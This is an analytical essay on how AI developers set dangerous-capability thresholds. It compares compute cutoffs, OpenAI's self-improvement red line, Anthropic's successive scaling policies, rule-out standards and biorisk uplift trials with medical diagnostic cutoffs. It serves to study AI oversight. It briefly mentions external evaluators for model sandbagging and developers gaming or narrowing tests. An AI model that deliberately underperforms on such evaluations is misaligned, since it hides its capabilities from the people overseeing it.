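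According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, a developer whose model crosses the threshold can contest the presumption by showing, from what the model can do, that it does not present a systemic risk. The Commission can itself also designate models as carrying systemic risk. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case, which is then decided on the model's capabilities.

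Compute thresholds are weak because the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic used an estimate that better algorithms were equivalent to a 2.8-fold increase in computation every year. At that rate, if a model took 10²⁵ operations, an equally capable one would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ a year later and 1.3 × 10²⁴ after two years, well below a threshold set at 10²⁵.

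DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, shows how this can happen. Pistillo notes that it reportedly beat leading American models on several benchmarks after training that cost about $5.6 million. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU's figure.

Anthropic estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.2-fold a year. Growth at that rate would take training runs from the European threshold to the Californian one, which is ten times higher, in about 19 months. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while missing smaller models that are as capable as the ones it was meant to cover. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the European threshold as algorithms and hardware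 improve, but the Commission would have to know how fast they are improving.

### A number without a test

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement includes a number but is far from a fixed test. A model can reach the threshold by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent". It can also reach it by speeding up OpenAI's own work, "sustainably for several months", so much that an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024.

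*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post from May 2026, argues that both would come too late. By the time a model is a better research scientist than any human, there is little time left to prepare. The fivefold speed-up is a lagging indicator, which shows a change only after it has happened. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would make 30 months of progress at the old pace before it had to stop. The post rounds this to about three years, and its author expects the pace to quickly rise above fivefold.

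The author also complains that nobody could tell whether OpenAI had crossed the threshold. OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, said how to recognise two steps of equal size, or specified how many months are "several". The rate of progress is also hard to measure. The post cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that better algorithms halve the computation a model needs every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95 per cent confidence interval). Over two years, the saving would be threefold at one end of that range and fortyfold at the other, so lawmakers who wanted to lower a compute threshold on a schedule would have the same problem.

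As a replacement, the author proposes a threshold based on the "time horizon" published by METR, an evaluation organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI would have to halt when the horizon passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading AI conference. An independent body would decide whether the horizon had passed that point. The author points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging but none for self-improvement. The author thought there were about two years to prepare, because the horizon was doubling about every three and a half months.

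The proposal is a clear improvement because it measures the model rather than its effects on the company, so it could give a warning sooner, and because it takes the decision away from OpenAI. The author admits that the figure of two months is somewhat arbitrary. It also needs a definition, since two months is about 350 hours if only normal working hours count and about 1,460 if every hour does. At the author's rate of doubling, this fourfold difference would move the halt by about seven months. To measure a two-month horizon directly, METR would need many tasks of about that length and skilled people to time on them.

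Even a precise threshold is of limited use if the developer can change what happens after a model crosses it. The post cites a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable protection, although OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

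### Saturation, gaming and wrong numbers

A test stops distinguishing between models once they all pass it. Supporters of fixed tests reply that a warning test is meant to be passed eventually, and that the developer should have the next one ready. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each level before training models that had reached the level below. It dropped the promise in March 2025 on the grounds that capabilities don't come in neat levels. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". This supports the objection, since good tests had become hard to find, but it also supports the reply, since Anthropic had given up its commitment to look for them in advance.

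Developers can also train towards a known test. If the tasks leak into the training data, the model may score well without having the general ability, and the developer will declare the threshold crossed too early. With dangerous capabilities, developers are more tempted to aim for a low score, for example by removing whatever would help with the listed tasks while leaving the model good at similar ones. Anthropic's 2023 rules addressed both problems by requiring testers to replace any task the model had memorised with one of similar difficulty, and to train the model beforehand on tasks that were similar but not identical to those in the test. An outside body could go further by publishing the type of task and the pass mark but keeping the tasks secret. Pistillo proposes that standards organisations agree on a list of precursor abilities for all developers to use, so that no company could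 choose the ones that suited it.

Neither remedy helps if the test is too cautious, as Anthropic came to believe its replication trigger was. Some needless safeguards are acceptable if a missed danger is many times worse than a false alarm. But a developer that expects to adopt them often will look for a way to avoid them, and under the 2023 policy, the company that had to adopt the safeguards would also have judged whether the test was too cautious.

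The most serious objection to fixing a test in advance is that developers are held to the number they chose even if it is wrong. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that it is difficult to say what passing half of Anthropic's tasks would mean for the risk to society. The paper suggests defining thresholds by the risk itself, for example a 0.01 percentage point increase in the chance of a biological catastrophe. The meaning of that threshold is obvious, but no test can measure it, so developers would again be arguing about estimates. Everyone can see whether a model has reached a pass mark, though nobody knows quite how much danger that represents.

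Supporters can answer that a wrong number is easier to find and fix than a vague phrase. Anyone can test a threshold of 10²⁵ operations against a list of existing models to see which ones it covers, but nobody can do that with "meaningful". The EU's rebuttable presumption also limits the damage from a wrong number, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold can contest its classification. A dangerous model below the threshold is still not covered unless the Commission notices and designates it.

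## The case for judging all the evidence against a described outcome

A fixed test based on scores or the size of a training run can miss a dangerous model because it doesn't measure the outcomes people fear, such as epidemics and attacks on hospitals. Some people therefore want developers to describe the outcome they fear and judge everything they know about a model against that description. The evidence would include test scores, laboratory trials, experts' opinions and reports of misuse.

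Danger also depends on things that no test of a model can measure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, including how many people want to misuse a model, how capable those people are, and how well prepared society is. They treat a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute as a worse one.

A described outcome also stays useful longer than a benchmark. "Helps a novice cause an epidemic" means much the same in 2026 as it did in 2023, whereas virology questions are of little use once models can answer them. Epoch AI found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. But it found that these were the only tests whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, so a developer that relies on other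 evidence becomes harder to check.

### Deriving a capability threshold from an acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI explain how a developer could get from a feared outcome to something it can test. The developer first sets a risk threshold, which limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. Other industries have long had such limits; in American aviation, a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The developer then builds a risk model, a map of the paths from a model's abilities to the harm, and uses it to set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit.

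Their example of a limit is that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage "must not increase by more than Y percentage points". Suppose the damage is $10 billion in a year and Y is 1. Suppose also that 20 criminal groups attempt such an attack each year, and that each must break into a well-defended network, spread through it unnoticed and destroy the backups. Without the model, a group has a 10 per cent chance of success at each step, so it succeeds at all three 0.1 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one group succeeds in a year is

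1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2.0 per cent.

The limit therefore allows a yearly chance of an attack of about 3.0 per cent. If the model helps only with breaking in, raising the chance of success at that step from 10 to 15 per cent, each group's overall chance becomes 0.15 per cent. The yearly chance of an attack is then 1 − 0.9985²⁰, or just under 3.0 per cent. The developer could set its capability threshold at 15 per cent success in breaking in, and test the model with volunteers on replica networks.

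Another model might help a little with every step, raising the chance of success at each from 10 to 11.5 per cent. Each group's overall chance is then 0.115³, or about 0.152 per cent, and the yearly chance of an attack rises by slightly more than 1 percentage point. This model exceeds the risk limit, but a test of break-ins alone would put it well below the threshold. A developer that assessed the whole path to harm could in principle catch it, but reliably telling 11.5 per cent from 10 per cent would take several thousand attempts with the model and as many without it.

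Koessler and colleagues state the limit in percentage points because a relative increase can mislead. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the invented case, the model that helps with break-ins raises the yearly chance of an attack by about half, which adds 1 percentage point. If the chance had started at 0.02 per cent, the same relative increase would have added only 0.01 of a point.

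### Why they would not rely on the estimate alone

Nobody has a good estimate of the number of criminal groups, which the calculation depends on. With 40 groups instead of 20, the model that raises break-ins to 15 per cent would add 1.9 points, and the developer would have to lower its threshold to about 12.6 per cent. Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the main weakness of risk thresholds. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers.

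An uncertain estimate is also easy to manipulate. A company that assumed 10 groups instead of 20 would halve the increase in risk it reported, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a different assessor about each step, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that nobody estimates the total.

People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which different regulators' limits on the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. If regulators of long-established industries differ by a factor of 100,000, AI developers are unlikely to find an obvious figure for Y.

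Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they make decisions. Their reason is that tests of capability are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. A risk threshold still lets a company hold biological and cyber dangers to the same standard. It also fixes the acceptable level of risk in advance, though they acknowledge that this gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate.

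### Anthropic's affirmative case

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced prespecified tests with an affirmative case, and its thresholds became descriptions of what an attacker could do. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the biological threshold, which covered a model that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific background in obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon. Staff were to imagine attackers with funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise, and compare what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. No single experiment can reproduce that comparison, so staff had to combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic collected this evidence in a Capability Report and added internal critique and advice from outside experts.

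### Version 3.0 and its reasons

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, explaining that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it, most notably in biology. It applied the safeguards anyway. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and its own doubts weakened the public case for doing so.

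Anthropic's other main reason was that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND describes its top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the intent of the policy. Instead, it limited its own plans to the standards it expected to meet alone and moved the more demanding ones into its recommendations for the industry.

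The new policy also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each one covers the threats, the evidence about the models and the safeguards in place, and gives Anthropic's view of the overall risk and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also discuss whether it believes its models have crossed any of the thresholds.

An overall judgement can still leave out something important. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed that August. For eleven months, the filters that block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had access to the models. The February report had not covered these platforms. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its assessment of the February risk from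 "very low" to "low". A capability test wouldn't have found the gap either, because the fault was in the safeguards. The requirement to review past reports at least gave the company an occasion to correct its judgement in public.

Outside review is meant to catch such omissions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly unredacted version of the report and can publish their disagreements. But the policy requires a review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report is significantly redacted. Anthropic has also arranged reviews that the policy did not require. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of the February report and published two versions, one on the text it had received and one that anticipated Anthropic's changes. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside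 its board, has been able to request a review, but by mid-August it had not done so, according to The Next Web.

### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

When a threshold is a description, a few words can decide whether it has been met. In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which concerns skilled teams developing new weapons rather than amateurs making known ones. The table compares the wording in Anthropic's version 3.0 with the current wording.

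| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who uses it | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Which work it covers | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole process, from design and testing to dissemination |
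| Possible harm | "far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Point of comparison | None given | Having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, with no AI model later than 2023 |

The new wording is more precise. It requires the model to do more, but it also covers less harmful weapons. Suppose a model helps a team design and produce a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs a specialist to work out how to spread it. The model crosses the old threshold because it has significantly helped, but it does not cross the new one because it has not replaced the specialist from end to end. A model that fully replaces the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 crosses the new threshold but not the old one. The first case will probably come up sooner, because a model is likely to be useful for some of the stages before it can handle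 all of them. If so, the new threshold is harder to reach in practice.

Anthropic presented the change as a clarification of what it had always meant. It added, in a passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, that its past arguments for why models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. This is only half of a back-test, because if the new threshold is harder to reach, a model that fell short of the old one will nearly always fall short of the new one too. It would be more useful to check whether any model that falls short of the new threshold would have crossed the old one.

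According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in its August report that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. "Significant uplift" is very close to the old threshold's "significantly help". This doesn't show that a model had crossed the old threshold, which also required harm far beyond COVID-19, and Anthropic said only that its models "may" provide such uplift. But under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to address directly whether a model had crossed the threshold.

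There is also evidence that the change was a clarification. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's safety document for its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes a decision made under the old wording. Experts had probed the model, and biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had attempted tasks with and without it. In a trial built around a catastrophic scenario, no participant produced a plan that graders judged both credible to carry out and greatly improved by the model. The model also tended to over-complicate experiments, and could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to "substitute for domain expertise". Anthropic therefore seems to have had substitution in mind before it changed the wording. That makes the May rewording look more honest, but it also means the company had been applying a stricter test than "significantly help" would suggest to most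 readers.

### Whether judgement favours the judge

Critics object that a judge with this much freedom will reach whatever conclusion suits them. With four independent readings of a threshold, the chance of at least one excuse was 76 per cent in the earlier calculation, and people can disagree on many more than four points in an argument from all the evidence. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. In a GovAI analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and so is in effect "grading its own homework".

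Defenders can reply that fixed tests did not remove this freedom. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could still decide that a test had been too conservative. A published argument also gives critics much more to challenge than a score alone does. A company can also use its discretion cautiously. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. This is weak evidence, since moving between two reassuring labels has much smaller consequences for a company than declaring a threshold crossed.

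Williams and Freund defend version 3.0 on different grounds. As they see it, Anthropic had three options if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It could pause as promised and fall behind its competitors, leave the promise in place but use an escape clause to avoid pausing, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. They disliked the change at first and still worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

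This is a good argument for modest promises, but it concerns what a company does after a model crosses a threshold, while the objection concerns how the company decides whether the model has crossed. The two are connected because, under the old policy, a crossing could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare one. Version 3.0 requires less of the company after a declaration, so it has less reason to bias its judgement, but the declaration also brings less protection. If Anthropic decided that a model had crossed the novel-weapons threshold, its plan would require it to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. The much stronger security that Anthropic thinks the danger would probably call for is only a recommendation to the industry.

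## The case for acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Whether a developer relies on fixed tests or overall judgement, somebody usually has to find that a model has crossed the threshold before the developer acts. That can take months when the evidence is unclear, and people may be using the model in the meantime. Under a rule-out standard, the developer instead treats the model as having crossed the threshold unless the developer can show that it hasn't.

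The main argument for acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out is that unnecessary safeguards do less harm than missing ones. A developer can switch off safeguards that prove unnecessary. If the threshold for action is a 5 per cent chance of danger, the developer would have to show that the chance is below 5 per cent, so showing that the model is "probably harmless" would not be enough.

A rule-out standard also removes an incentive for bad testing. If a developer has to act only on proof of danger, it benefits from weak elicitation and long delays. Under a rule-out standard, it has a reason to test thoroughly and promptly, because the safeguards stay on while the results are inconclusive.

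### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic acted on this kind of doubt in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of stronger safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The doubt was about the 2024 threshold on weapons help for people with a basic scientific background. The system card, a safety report published with the model, describes most of Anthropic's tests as "rule-out" evaluations. A model that scores poorly on them is very unlikely to be dangerous, but proving that a high-scoring model is dangerous takes harder "rule-in" tests, which usually involve human participants.

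| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Uplift up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 0.5 rules the ability out; above 0.8 rules it in | 0.83 and 0.72 |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the bar, like the previous model |
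| Questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of laboratory research questions | Match humans on all four | Matched or beat humans on three |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as high. This was below the 2.8-fold uplift that Anthropic treated as the limit of acceptable risk, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic still judged the result too close to rule out the capability threshold. That was reasonable because the groups were so small that a few different participants could have raised the uplift above the limit.

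The upper threshold, five times the control group's score, is harder to understand. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the control group scored 25 per cent, so the threshold would be 125 per cent, and that Anthropic had not said whether a score could exceed 100 per cent.

On one of the virology tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored above the bar for ruling the ability in. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 0.55 and 0.635, in the middle range where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 and made no finding about Opus 4, so it weighed the evidence as a whole in both cases, and a rule-out standard evidently still requires judgement.

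Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. After its previous model, the company had decided to prepare the Level 3 safeguards early so that they would be ready and it could start improving them. They included classifiers that block help with biological weapons and, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, more than 100 security controls. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was too close for Anthropic to rule out the risk, though the company did not claim to know that the model was risky.

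### OpenAI's ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. According to the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, the company treated the launch as High capability in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

The results were mixed here too. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, the model scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below the median expert's 42 per cent. On questions about practical know-how, it beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert's score of 63 per cent, but not the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven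 experts who tried the model found that it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that some of its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI acted because it judged that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of small improvements could carry a model across the threshold without any one of them looking important. An OpenAI staff member, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), said that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

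The AI Lab Watch blog objected in its post *ChatGPT Agent* that the model performed much like o3. If so, OpenAI probably should have acted sooner, because a company that describes a model as on the cusp of a threshold has not ruled out that the model has crossed it.

### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic was calling this situation the "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high.

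A test can stop giving useful information while the chance of danger is still high enough to require action. Suppose a developer should act if the chance that a model is dangerous is at least 5 per cent, and the chance for its current model is 20 per cent. The developer has a quick test that 98 per cent of dangerous models pass. If 60 per cent of harmless models pass too, a failure lowers the chance of danger to about 1 per cent, which is enough to rule it out, while a pass raises it to only 29 per cent. Later, when 95 per cent of harmless models pass, a pass leaves the chance at 20.5 per cent, which is still about four times the level at which the developer should act.

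Ho and Berg reached a similar conclusion from eight AI companies' tests. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, largely because the tests were so uninformative. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the danger was plausible and nobody had good evidence against it.

### The laboratory trials

The obvious way to resolve this uncertainty is to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people attempted basic tasks. Those with the model did no better than those with only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts thought.

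A much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with the developers' safety classifiers off. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that model parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

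Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

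The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. A developer that looked only at such tests would probably overestimate how much its model helps in a laboratory.

The laboratory trial can't settle the matter, however, because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95 per cent confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a cut of about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks, their best estimate for a typical task was a 1.4-fold increase, with an upper bound of 2.6.

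The trial bears on Anthropic's decision because participants had access to the Claude Opus 4 series. Even the upper bound of its estimate is below the 2.8-fold uplift that Anthropic considered acceptable, so the model may well have been short of the threshold when Anthropic activated ASL-3. But the trial measured separate tasks and did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The result is good reason to think the risk in mid-2025 was lower than many feared, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic should have waited.

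Waiting would also have taken a long time. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that the trial took a team of four over a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. GPT-5 became available to participants about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, even the newest model in the trial was six months old. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

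METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check what the quicker tests mean. This could work for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, but it wouldn't work for a release that the developer can't reverse.

There has been little sign of such a programme since. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), still relied on the 153-person trial and called the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial by the AI developer Reflection. Novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan using either Reflection's Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection's laboratory trials were still at an early stage. Because the trial compared Beam with Kimi K3,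 it also didn't measure how much help Kimi K3 already gives.

### Google DeepMind's early-warning alerts

METR also argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because classifiers can take months to develop. Google DeepMind's early-warning alerts are meant to provide that time, much as doctors use labels such as prediabetes for people close to a diagnostic cutoff. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), Google DeepMind's critical level for biology that May was a model that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor", substantially increasing the actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

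An alert and a rule-out standard can require different actions for the same model. Suppose the critical level is 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, the alert is set at 40, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that the developer must switch safeguards on unless the chance that the model has reached the critical level is below 5 per cent. If the developer knows nothing else about the model, a score of 41 means about a 4 per cent chance that its true level is 50 or more. That score triggers the alert, so the developer starts to prepare, but it has still ruled out the critical level. A score of 43 means about an 8 per cent chance, so the developer should switch the safeguards on now. An alert works best while models still get clearly different scores, because once every model scores near the top, it can't show how much time is left.

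### Whether doubt persuades anyone else

The rule-out standard worked reasonably well for Anthropic's own safeguards, but the company concluded that its uncertainty made for a "weak external case" for action by others. The probability that justifies acting depends on what the action costs. A developer can be right to use filters on its own models when there is a 5 per cent chance that they have crossed the threshold, while a government that thinks industry-wide rules cost ten times as much, relative to the danger they avert, would wait until the chance was about 34 per cent.

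Evidence would be more persuasive if outsiders agreed beforehand on what it would mean. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. Their forecasts also converged after they saw the Active Site results and each other's estimates. Trials can therefore help build the public case, but they are slow, and a developer loses little by acting on its doubts in the meantime.

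Repeated precaution may also lead people to take warnings less seriously. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeated the statement about having no definitive evidence almost word for word. If a developer says the same about every new model, readers learn very little about the latest one and may stop paying attention. Defenders can reply that a filter works whether or not anyone is alarmed. Outsiders don't necessarily dismiss such announcements, either. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent as an example for other developers. But a developer that needed others to respond urgently would have to explain what had changed since its last warning.

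### Treating a model "as if" it had crossed

A developer that treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold can indefinitely put off determining whether the model has crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic said it was still evaluating whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3. In 2026 it was still saying, similarly, that it would "treat" a later model, Claude Opus 5, as having the capabilities described in its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons.

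If the safeguards are the same, people are equally safe with or without a formal finding that a model has crossed the threshold. Requiring a finding first would delay the safeguards and give the developer a reason not to make one. This is a strong argument for applying safeguards without a finding, but a finding also commits the developer to a claim that later evidence can contradict. If Anthropic had declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, the Active Site trial would have counted against that claim. The statement "We cannot rule it out" is compatible with almost any result from that trial, so the developer learns less about whether its threshold or its tests were any good.

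Other obligations can depend on whether a model has officially reached a level. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* notes that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it treated a model as ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It was hard to tell whether OpenAI had met all the obligations of its High level. AI Lab Watch complained that OpenAI hadn't said whether it had put the required security controls in place, and that outsiders could hardly have disproved a claim that it had.

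A developer may also require stronger evidence to rule out a threshold when the safeguards impose little burden. Anthropic found the burden of ASL-3 reasonable, and it didn't accept an uplift below its own bar as proof that Claude Opus 4 was safe. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of its next biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that this conclusion depended mostly on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. Even if ten randomly chosen experts all found a model unhelpful, as many as 26 per cent of all such experts might still find it useful, at 95 per cent confidence. With three experts, the figure is 63 per cent.

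That doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, since experts can judge why a model fails as well as whether it does. But a developer can weaken a rule-out standard without changing its wording, by accepting less evidence that a model is safe. Developers don't always do this when safeguards are expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a level at which its own rules could require it to halt development.

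## How medicine chose its diagnostic cutoffs

A model's danger may be a matter of degree, although OpenAI implied that a model either has Critical capabilities or lacks them when it announced that it could not rule them out. If danger rises steeply at some level of ability, experts can look for that level, and later evidence can show that they put the threshold in the wrong place. If danger rises smoothly, no level is special and the threshold is a convention, like a speed limit.

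The three views of how to define a threshold differ on this question. Supporters of fixed tests can accept a cutoff set by convention, as long as nobody moves it to suit a result. People who would judge all the evidence against a described outcome need a real difference between models that fit the description and models that don't. A rule-out standard needs a level to rule out, and if danger rises smoothly, people can keep disagreeing about which level to choose. The history of the cutoffs for blood sugar, blood pressure and bone density shows how doctors have dealt with this question.

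### Diabetes and the search for a bend

People with diabetes have too much glucose in their blood, which over years damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart. Researchers used to call a glucose reading abnormal if it was more than two standard deviations above the average for people without the disease. If readings follow a bell curve, that rule labels about 2.5 per cent of that group abnormal regardless of their health, so it can't show where harm begins.

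The Pima, a Native American people in Arizona with a very high rate of diabetes, seemed to offer a better basis for a cutoff. Rushforth, Miller and Bennett (1979), in *Fasting and Two-hour Post-Load Glucose Levels for the Diagnosis of Diabetes*, measured glucose in 1,366 people after a fast and again two hours after a sugary drink. Among adults aged 25 and over who were not taking diabetes drugs, the readings formed two overlapping humps that crossed at a fasting level of about 136 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The researchers found the eye and kidney damage typical of diabetes in 2 of the 391 people with fasting levels below 144 mg/dL, and in 43 of the 130 people at or above that level.

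In the same year, the US National Diabetes Data Group set the fasting cutoff for diabetes at 140 mg/dL. *Development of retinopathy and proteinuria in relation to plasma-glucose concentrations* (1980), a follow-up study of the Pima, supported it. Within three years, retinopathy (damage to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye) had developed in 1 per cent of the 181 people who started below 140 and 13 per cent of the 39 who started higher. That 13 per cent is only about five people, but the cutoff did appear to separate two groups.

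In most other populations, the distribution of blood glucose has a single hump with a long tail rather than two humps. The World Health Organization's *Definition and diagnosis of diabetes mellitus and intermediate hyperglycemia* (2006) cites an analysis of data from 26 countries in which the point where two humps crossed ranged from 103 to 153 mg/dL. WHO also cautions that such a crossing point may have nothing to do with health.

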